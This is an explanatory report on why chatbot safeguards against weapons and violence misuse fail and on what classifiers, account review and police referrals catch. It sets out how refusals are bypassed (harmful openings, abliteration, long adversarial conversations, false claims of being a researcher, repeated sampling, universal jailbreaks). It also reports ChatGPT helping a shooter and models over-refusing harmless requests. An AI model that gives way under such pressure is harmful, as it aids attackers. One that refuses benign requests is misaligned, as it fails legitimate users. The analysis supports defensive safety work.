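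Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, and it opened with one of two stock refusals 96.1 percent of the time. The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. Starting that version's answers with the first few words of a refusal had much of the same effect as safety training, lowering the rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase.

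The probability of a complete harmful reply is the probability that it starts, multiplied by the probability that it continues once started:

P(whole reply) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Training can make harmful replies very rare just by reducing the chance that a reply opens harmfully, without reducing the chance that the chatbot continues from such an opening. Suppose the first chance is one in a thousand and the second is 90 percent. The chatbot will pass nearly any ordinary test, but if some wording or plain chance produces a harmful opening, little stops it from continuing. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, once a reply had begun to comply, the safety-trained model went on to produce harmful content in 42 to 57 percent of cases.

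Training makes it easy for a model to learn the shortcut of refusing only at the start of a reply. People who write example answers for training do not write ones that start helping with a bomb and then refuse. Later in training, the developer scores the model's own replies. By then, almost all of its replies to harmful requests begin with a refusal, so the model is hardly ever penalized for what it would have written after starting to help.

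Qi and colleagues tried to fix the fault by training the same model further on 256 examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The rate of 42 to 57 percent fell to about 3 to 5 percent, while a score for general usefulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5.

Later work suggests that the weakness comes from the way models are usually trained and that developers could avoid it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, across three models. Later in the reply, between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression was still 2.7 times as strong. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harm in models became clearer as a harmful reply went on, so a model often has the information it would need to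 stop.

The original account also does not fully fit current chatbots. In Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark, some replies began as refusals and then gave help, so a good opening does not guarantee a good reply. OpenAI's move to "safe completion" makes the later text matter more, because a reply that only partly declines has to stay safe throughout.

### A narrow feature inside the model

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. A "direction" is a pattern across those numbers that can be stronger or weaker for a given message. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single direction in each largely controlled refusal. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless ones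 when they strengthened it. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Nobody can do this to ChatGPT from the chat window, since it requires access to the model's internals. But the finding helps explain how abliteration can remove nearly all of a model's refusals and leave a working chatbot. Refusal seems to be a fairly small addition to a model that keeps all of its knowledge. More relevant to ordinary users is the finding that some jailbreak texts weaken the same internal signal without that access. A reworded request could get an answer because its wording produces too weak a signal.

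Later research suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that they correspond to different directions. Those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) describes two studies from 2025 with similar findings. One found many directions that can each control refusal. The other found separate signals for harmfulness and for refusal, and the harmfulness signal could persist even when a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal.

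That last result is encouraging because it means some failures happen after the model has detected the danger, so a developer could try to link the two signals more closely. Just making the model refuse more often would be a poor remedy. In *There Is More to Refusal*, strengthening any of the directions produced much the same trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

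### What a long conversation changes

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company was writing about users in distress. In its example, a chatbot correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its own rules.

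Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline for a weapons request. They tested three open-weight models, using one copy of each as the chatbot and a second copy to play a persistent user. Meta's safety model, Llama Guard, labeled every reply safe or unsafe. For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives at every step and followed every branch, producing 2,048 paths from each starting point. For long ones, they ran 2,500 conversations per model. The table shows the share of safe replies to the weapons request.

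| Model | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 100 percent | 55 percent | 38 percent |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 100 percent | 61 percent | 44 percent |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | 100 percent | 52 percent | 36 percent |

All three models would have scored perfectly on a single-question test. Their scores fell 39 to 48 percentage points by the sixth reply and another 16 or 17 over the next 45 replies. The last column also understates how many conversations included an unsafe reply, because a conversation whose 51st reply was safe may have contained an unsafe one earlier.

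These numbers come from one weapons request, three fairly small models and one automated grader, with no other safeguards in place. They show that the decline can be large, but they aren't an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude. The closest evidence on commercial products is a study by Cisco, which sells security products. Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* reports that Cisco found none of the chatbots it tested, including those four companies' models, completely safe against sustained conversation.

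Longer conversations weaken refusals partly because the model has to connect messages that are far apart, such as the rifle owner's early threat and, 40 messages later, his harmless-looking question about packing. Models get worse at this as the text grows. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* reports that Anthropic's researchers found even leading models were up to 30 times more likely to miss a subtly dangerous action near the end of a long interaction.

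The chatbot's own earlier replies also matter. They become part of the text it is continuing, so once it has conceded something, a further concession fits the pattern better than a sudden refusal. Salmani and Lewis found some support for this. As their conversations went on, Llama Guard labeled more of the simulated user's messages safe, yet the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. The researchers reasonably caution, though, that a mild-looking follow-up can still refer back to a harmful goal.

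Medical studies have found a similar effect with newer models. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 conversations, each with three messages from a user who said they meant to treat themselves. Unsafe replies rose from 26.4 percent at the first message to 63.0 percent at the second, then fell to 53.1 percent at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4 percent later produced an unsafe one. A comparison based on single questions would have rated one model safer than GPT-5.4 Mini, since 25.8 percent of its first replies were unsafe, against 33.8 percent. But that model later gave an unsafe reply in 96.2 percent of the conversations it had started safely, against 70.9 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

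Models may also be less consistent in declining to answer than in giving a correct answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) gave models medical questions with the possible answers either listed all at once or spread over several messages. Spreading them out cut accuracy by 16.4 percentage points and the rate at which models declined to choose an answer by 32.4 points. The models declined because of uncertainty, not safety, so the parallel with weapons requests is loose.

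Pressure from the user may weaken refusals more than the number of messages does. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models on harmful agent tasks, once in a single exchange and once over many steps. Refusal rates differed by only about 6 percentage points on average, and four models refused more often in the longer version. The two tests were built separately, so this was not a controlled comparison. It still suggests that pressure matters more, because the extra steps in an agent task are mostly the model's own work, whereas in the other studies a user keeps pushing.

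Repeating the safety policy during a conversation helps somewhat. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that accept images, found that harmful replies increased in longer dialogues but that such reminders reinforced the policy. OpenAI has also reported progress, estimating in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm.

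For threats to other people, the more relevant account is OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. They are meant for cases like the man who makes threats on Monday and asks about packing on Thursday. OpenAI says safe responses in harm-to-others tests improved by 16 percent within long conversations and by 52 percent across separate ones. It gives no starting rates, so the gains are hard to interpret. A 16 percent improvement on a rate of 50 percent could mean 58 percent if the gain is relative, or 66 percent if it is in percentage points. The notes are also presumably tied to an account, so they would not help with a user who opens a new one.

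### A purpose that the chatbot cannot check

Some users persist by explaining who they are. After a refusal, a user says that he is a novelist, a nurse or a researcher, and the chatbot has to decide how much weight to give the claim. It can judge whether the claim fits the rest of the conversation, but it can't contact an employer to confirm it.

A standard rule of probability shows how much a claim should count:

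odds of harm after the claim = odds before × (share of harmful users who would make it ÷ share of legitimate users who would make it)

Suppose one user in 100 who asks a certain question means harm. If half of the harmful users and half of the legitimate ones would say they were doing research, one in 100 of those who say so still means harm, so the claim doesn't help the chatbot tell them apart. Hardly any legitimate user would admit to harmful intent, so an admission is strong evidence of harm and makes refusing easy. This probably explains much of why self-declared terrorists got so little out of the models in Tech Against Terrorism's October round, while self-declared researchers got more.

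The fraction also changes once people learn which explanations work. If a chatbot begins to accept a certain explanation, dishonest users can learn to give it, and it becomes weaker evidence. A developer can respond by training the model to discount the explanation, but the model is then also more likely to refuse people who give it truthfully.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) examined what happens when users clarify their intent after a refusal. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with partial help, so a firm first answer gave no lasting protection. In a separate statistical model, however, safer first replies did predict safer conversations overall, so the first reply has some predictive value, though it is weak. The researchers consider a model's failure to update on new information the main barrier to helpfulness. Honest users do need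 a chatbot that responds to explanations, but such a chatbot will also respond to convincing false ones, and in the paper's results each clarifying message came with a modest drop in safety.

### Why asking again can work

Random variation in ChatGPT's replies may partly explain why Follman's second account got help after his first had not, and a person who can keep asking needs only one helpful reply.

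Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent over 10 attempts and about 64 percent over 50. To keep that chance below 5 percent over 50 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in a thousand. A guardrail that does very well on a benchmark can therefore offer poor protection against someone who keeps trying.

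Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. One reason is that p varies between requests. An average of 2 percent could mean that the chatbot answers every request 2 percent of the time, or that it always answers two requests in 100 and never answers the other 98, in which case repeating the same words gains nothing. It might also answer a tenth of requests 20 percent of the time and the rest never. Fifty attempts would then get answers to almost all of that tenth and none of the rest, or about 10 percent overall, compared with the 64 percent the formula predicts. Such variation always makes the average result lower than the formula predicts from the average p.

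To measure how often a model changes its reply to the same request, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models 20 times each, varying the random choices and the amount of randomness allowed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests got more than one kind of reply (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). The figure for weapons may be lower, because the least stable requests concerned copyright and those containing plainly violent words were somewhat more stable than average. Some of the apparent changes were errors by the software that graded the replies.

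Repetition helps most with borderline requests and may not work on those a model firmly refuses. Qi and colleagues link the weakness to shallow refusals, since a random change in the first few words of a reply may be enough to get past them. Their repair reduced the success rate of repeated sampling under varied settings from 54.9 to 11.3 percent on one set of requests.

Attempts within one conversation also affect each other. By a rough calculation from the rates *TAF-MED* reports, about 87 percent of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe reply if the three replies in each had failed independently. The actual figure was 71.6 percent, because failures clustered in the same conversations.

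Someone who changes his approach after each refusal, as GAO's investigators did, may raise p with each attempt, in which case the formula understates his chances. The company can lower his chances by noticing the repeated attempts and closing the account. The user also has to recognize a success. If 50 attempts produce three different sets of instructions, a beginner may have no idea which is right.

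### What better training could fix

One way to sort these causes is to ask whether a careful expert, given only the same text as the chatbot, would have refused. If so, the chatbot failed in judgment or consistency, and better training could in principle prevent the failure. If the expert would have helped, training the model on more examples won't solve the problem.

Training can clearly fix shallow refusals, since researchers have already reduced them in small models with little downside. The decline over long conversations is mostly fixable too. An expert who had read a user's threats would not forget them 40 messages later, or feel bound to keep helping because he had helped before. Developers could train on long conversations as well as single questions, and OpenAI says it has begun to. Random switches between refusing and helping are also avoidable when the right answer is clear, as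 it was in ChatGPT's exchange with Follman, because what he described was recognizably a mass shooting.

Gaps in coverage are harder to fix. A developer can close each one it finds, but Claude v1.3's role-play patch shows how little that can achieve. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't close the gaps unless safety training covers as wide a range as the model's abilities. They also doubt that developers can fully remove the conflict between helping and refusing if they add safety only after teaching a model everything else. They were judging the methods of 2023. The improvement since then suggests that developers can reduce the conflict considerably, though GAO's results show that they had not eliminated it by the spring of 2026.

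The expert would do no better than the chatbot at detecting a consistent lie about a dual-use request. He also couldn't connect two halves of a plan if the user sent one to ChatGPT and the other to Gemini, or used two accounts. Both failures come from having only the conversation to judge by, so preventing them would require outside information, such as a verified identity or a record of the user's other activity.

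For the most dangerous material, a company can avoid having to judge who is lying by refusing everybody, as OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons requires. If a company answers questions about firearms or cameras, some people who lie about their reasons for asking will get answers too.

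## Whether other defences catch what refusals miss

A rule to refuse everybody works only as reliably as the model applies it, so companies also rely on classifiers and account review.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built around a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a chatbot may and may not discuss. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes sample requests and replies, both allowed and forbidden. Software then translates and paraphrases the samples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add ordinary harmless text and train the classifier on the whole collection.

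The rewritten samples matter because refusal training tends to cover too few languages and formats, as Wei and colleagues argued. To restrict another subject, Anthropic can extend the list and generate new samples, which should be much quicker than collecting real ones.

The 2025 system uses one classifier to check the request and another to check the reply as the chatbot writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. The system therefore keeps checking after the chatbot has started to comply, which shallow refusal training does not do.

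### What the classifiers stopped, and at what cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, or more than six answered with similar detail to that model. One tester seemed to have succeeded, but only because Anthropic had installed the classifier incorrectly, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged a reply.

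The prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then trained a lighter version to block information on chemical weapons and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts held back from its training. It stopped over 95 percent of them, while the same chatbot without classifiers refused 14 percent. Refusals on real Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7 percent. Anthropic could afford to run this version, but people had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype instead, so in 2025 the company had not shown that a single system could be both strong and affordable.

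*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to showing that. The system first runs a probe, a calculation that uses very little compute, on the numbers the chatbot produces internally as it writes. If the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a larger classifier scores the request and reply together, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

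The probe and the larger classifier caught more attacks together than either did alone. When several detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts, the probe's ranking matched the larger classifier's less closely than another ordinary classifier's did, so the probe and the larger classifier are less likely to miss the same attacks.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. It used 3.5 percent of the previous generation's computing power. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover and failed on at least one of the eight target questions.

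The savings are better established than the gain in strength. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation over 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. All the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

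Mother Jones cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day, so even a filter that refused only one in 2,000 would refuse more than 1.25 million daily. The rate alone does not show how many of those refusals would be mistakes.

### Weapons that the classifiers may not cover

Anthropic gave its human testers only questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Neither the homemade bomb nor the attack on the electrical grid in GAO's test clearly falls into those categories. Claude could therefore have failed GAO's test even if these classifiers worked as Anthropic intended.

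Anthropic could write a constitution for firearms, but many people have lawful reasons to ask about rifles. A classifier that caught the same share of harmful requests would therefore probably block requests from many more legitimate users.

The measure of success would have to change too. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct answers at nearly every step, and the project may well fail if the chatbot answers only six questions out of ten. Someone planning a shooting may have only one question, so a single answer could be enough to help them.

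The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with companies to test their safeguards by attacking them, has found the same unevenness. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier one to answer biological misuse requests, using an already public weakness. Doing the same with the later one took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

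But the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without one. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

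The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Needing six or seven hours of expert work would put off most amateurs but would do little to stop an organized group that could hire an expert.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewing the account debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and OpenAI banned the account. The company later confirmed these events, according to Mother Jones.

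On February 10, 2026, the user, an 18-year-old, killed two relatives at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that she had a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

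Much of the rest is allegation. Survivors and families claim that an internal safety team recommended telling the police and that leaders overruled it, putting the company's reputation first. They also say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), another executive, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

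The province is suing as well, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thinking. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports 37 other US lawsuits over the shooting. The public can't yet check the claim about ChatGPT's influence. OpenAI has given the conversations to the Canadian police but refused to show them to the province, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

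British Columbia asserts in its complaint that one phone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but the police already knew about the attacker. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point had confiscated guns there and later returned them, though authorities say she used different guns in the attack. A report from OpenAI might have prompted the police to act, or it might have been one more warning that didn't prevent the attack.

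The ban itself achieved little. Follman needed about a minute to open a second ChatGPT account, and a specialist in threat assessment told Mother Jones that people often get around a ban and carry on. A ban can also make the company lose track of someone it had reason to worry about. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that it has since improved its detection of repeat violators, though the company gave no figures.

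### The Florida State University shooting

Review would have had very little time to work before the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people and injured six. The television station WCTV obtained the accused man's ChatGPT conversations from a state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones's summary of WCTV's findings, he had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. Three minutes before the shooting, he asked how to make a gun ready to fire. ChatGPT explained and offered to tailor the answer if he had a different model of gun.

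No human reviewer could have stepped in within three minutes, so only the model or an automatic filter could have withheld that answer. By itself, the question might have come from any new gun owner. The earlier conversations offered more evidence, but only if something had connected them. OpenAI has said that it identified the account after learning of the shooting in late April 2025 and then passed the information to the police. It has not said whether its systems had flagged the account earlier.

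The conversations are evidence of what the accused man asked and what ChatGPT told him, but they do not establish that he would have failed without it or that OpenAI is legally responsible. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating OpenAI, partly because of this case, and Tom's Hardware lists a Florida case among the safety lawsuits against the company. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

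### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI has become more willing to report users to the police. In August 2025, two months after the Tumbler Ridge ban, it wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In late February 2026, after the shooting, it told Canadian leaders that it had made its criteria more flexible, so that it could report a user who had not discussed a target, a means and a time. It also said that under these criteria it would report the account it had banned in June 2025. By April, OpenAI had dropped the "may", writing that "we notify law enforcement" in such cases.

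The risk still has to be "imminent and credible", so whether OpenAI reports an account depends largely on what it means by "imminent". An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. If the company would now report the June 2025 account, its reviewers must be reading the word broadly, and outsiders cannot tell how broadly.

CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports further changes that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. That would be fast enough for a case like Florida State's if the system recognized the danger. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.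 This moves them from the intent rule to something closer to the information rule, so ChatGPT may refuse a teenager's innocent question about a security camera.

OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

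In one of the cases that OpenAI cited as a success, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but otherwise a man was locked up over some messages to a chatbot.

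Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms". He added that police have often failed to react appropriately to the reports they receive. OpenAI has given similar reasons for its caution, citing users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

British Columbia has a good reply to any suggestion that OpenAI's privacy promises to its users prevented it from contacting the authorities. According to Tom's Hardware, the company already had the shooter's name, email address and general location, and its privacy policy at the time allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. This doesn't address German's worry about how many harmless people the police would investigate if companies reported more readily. Despite this worry, he thinks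 companies should be liable when a product encourages people to do harm.

### Why most flags would be wrong

How serious German's problem is depends on how rare dangerous conversations are. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that an automatic monitor catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. Ten million conversations would then include 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor would catch 95. It would also flag about 50,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. The general rule is:

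share of flags that are right = dangerous conversations flagged ÷ all conversations flagged

In this example, 95 of the 50,095 flags are correct, or about one in 530. The figures are invented, but any monitor that looks for something very rare has the same problem.

Catching all 100 dangerous conversations would barely help, since still only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Reducing false flags would help much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.005 percent of harmless conversations, it would raise about 500 false flags alongside the 95 correct ones, so roughly one flag in six would be correct. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce false flags, but the monitor would then miss more dangerous conversations.

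If people review the flags before anyone calls the police, a larger share of the reports will be correct. Suppose the reviewers recognize 90 percent of the dangerous conversations that reach them and wrongly pass on 1 percent of the harmless ones. From the original 50,095 flags, the police would receive about 86 correct reports and 500 mistaken ones, so about one report in seven would be right. Reviewing the flags at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours, and ChatGPT probably handles far more than ten million conversations every day.

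Repeated flags on one account are more informative than a single flag. Suppose the same percentages apply to users, so that one user in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor flags 95 percent of that user's conversations. If the flags were independent, a second one would raise the chance that the user is dangerous from one in 530 to about one in four. In practice they are not independent, because a crime novelist may set off the monitor every day for the same innocent reason. Reviewers still have good reason to look at patterns over time, as OpenAI says its staff do.

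### Conversations that no company sees

A reviewer can only assess conversations that the company is able and willing to read. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans, and OpenAI rarely looks at what they write. The company reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source told Mother Jones that they are often "a total blind spot". This may matter because a specialist who had seen about half a dozen threat cases involving chatbots said that most of them concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces.

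Classifiers and account review don't stop people who run open-weight models themselves. A classifier like Anthropic's works because the company runs it alongside the chatbot on its own servers. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can leave the classifier out, and has no account for anyone to review or ban. The model's only built-in protection is its training, which a jailbreak can get past, as NBC News found, and abliteration can remove.

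The developer can't fix the copies that people already have, either. If Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can update the classifier for every Claude user at once, but the owner of a downloaded model doesn't have to accept an update. These limits apply to private copies, but a company that offers an open-weight model through its own website can still add classifiers and review accounts.

One possible defence is to leave certain dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this filtering can work, but says it remains unclear how precisely developers can target it. Filtering would probably work better for pathogens than for firearms, because ordinary books and websites contain so much information about guns.

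The institute estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. If a leading company's model gains a dangerous new ability, strong safeguards on that model could delay the ability's spread by about that long, giving governments some time to prepare. The delay helps much less with rifles and homemade bombs, because models that anyone can already download probably contain enough information about them.

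### Figures that companies would have to publish

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing any particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of conversations that ChatGPT ended.

OpenAI already publishes figures of this kind on other subjects. In the second half of 2025, it received 10 emergency requests for user data from governments and disclosed data in one case. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has also published test results for a new detector of abusive images, which The Indian Express reports flagged 48 percent fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones. Each flag was therefore about twice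 as likely to be right. A similar result for violent threats would be useful, especially if it included the actual share of flags that were right.

The table lists the figures that would let outsiders judge each layer.

| Layer | Figure to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Failure rate and over-refusal rate for each subject, including firearms and explosives | Good results on nerve agents may not carry over to guns |
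| Automatic flags | Number of flags, and the share that reviewers upheld | Most flags may be false |
| Account review | Typical and longest times from flag to decision | A correct decision can come too late |
| Bans | Share of banned users who return, and how soon the company notices | The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account |
| Police referrals | Number by country, with outcomes, including people whom the police cleared | Referrals can prevent attacks and can also harm innocent people |
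| All layers together | Share of test attackers who get usable help before anything stops them | Several layers may miss the same person |

The last of these is the hardest to measure, because a company can't estimate how many dangerous users it misses by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the invented example, the monitor missed five dangerous conversations among nearly ten million, so a reviewer would have to read about two million to find one.

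Companies could instead let outside testers open ordinary accounts and behave like would-be attackers for several weeks. The reviewers should not know which accounts are tests, though someone would have to intercept any report before it reached the police. The testers could record which defence reacted first and whether they had already got what they wanted by that point.

Companies should also publish what they find when a real attacker has used their chatbot, including whether any layer of defence had flagged the account and what staff did next. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the public first learned these details from the Wall Street Journal.

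## Whether a chatbot's answer adds anything to a web search

A chatbot's uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with it and what he could have done without it. Even a full record of his conversations would not show this difference. Measuring it requires a comparison group of similar people who attempt the same task with every ordinary source except a chatbot. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random. If people chose for themselves, the more capable ones might mostly pick the chatbot, and their ability would be mistaken for uplift.

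Uplift can be a ratio or a difference:

relative uplift = success rate with the chatbot ÷ success rate without it

absolute uplift = success rate with the chatbot − success rate without it

A chatbot's effect can look very different as a ratio of success rates than as a difference between them. If a chatbot raises the success rate on a very hard task from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it triples the rate but adds only two successes for every thousand people who try. If it raises the rate on an easier task from 20 to 30 percent, it multiplies the rate by only 1.5 but adds 100 successes per thousand. The two extra successes could still do more harm than the 100 if the hard task is making a pathogen and the easy one is picking a lock.

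### Information that anyone can find

Mother Jones reports that after the Las Vegas explosion, an OpenAI spokesperson said ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had given warnings. Walker bases the case for looser guardrails on the same point, arguing that refusing to give an attacker information he can find anyway protects nobody.

A person who could find information through a web search might not have found it or put it to use. A search engine returns a list of pages, but the user still has to know what to search for, choose between sources that disagree, put the steps in order, notice what is missing and adapt everything to his own situation. A chatbot can do much of that within one conversation. Andrea Ringrose, a threat-assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that users can now create "an action plan that they otherwise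 would have been incapable of assembling themselves".

GAO took the same view when it contrasted the hours its chatbots needed with the "weeks or months" a person might need. GAO had no baseline, as Anthropic objected, so the longer figure is only an estimate.

Planning is also only part of an attack. Kevin Walsh of GAO acknowledged to Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the store for anyone. If planning takes three weeks with a search engine and one day with a chatbot, and obtaining the materials takes two weeks either way, the chatbot cuts the total from five weeks to about two. That is a proportionally smaller saving than in planning time alone, but it still leaves less time for the attacker to reconsider or for someone to notice.

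The Decoder reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and that some received guides which OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. It says whether chatbots create new risks or just make public information easier to find is still an open question. The employees were judging whether a student could understand the guides, not whether a beginner could carry out such work, which researchers have tested in a laboratory.

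### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All participants worked for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, without instruction, on five tasks that modeled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

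Four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five people with the internet alone (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the chatbot group would have reversed the order, so the result does not prove that the chatbots were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent, respectively. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if chatbots doubled the odds of success.

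In the cell culture task (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 percent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. This gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Across the tasks, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

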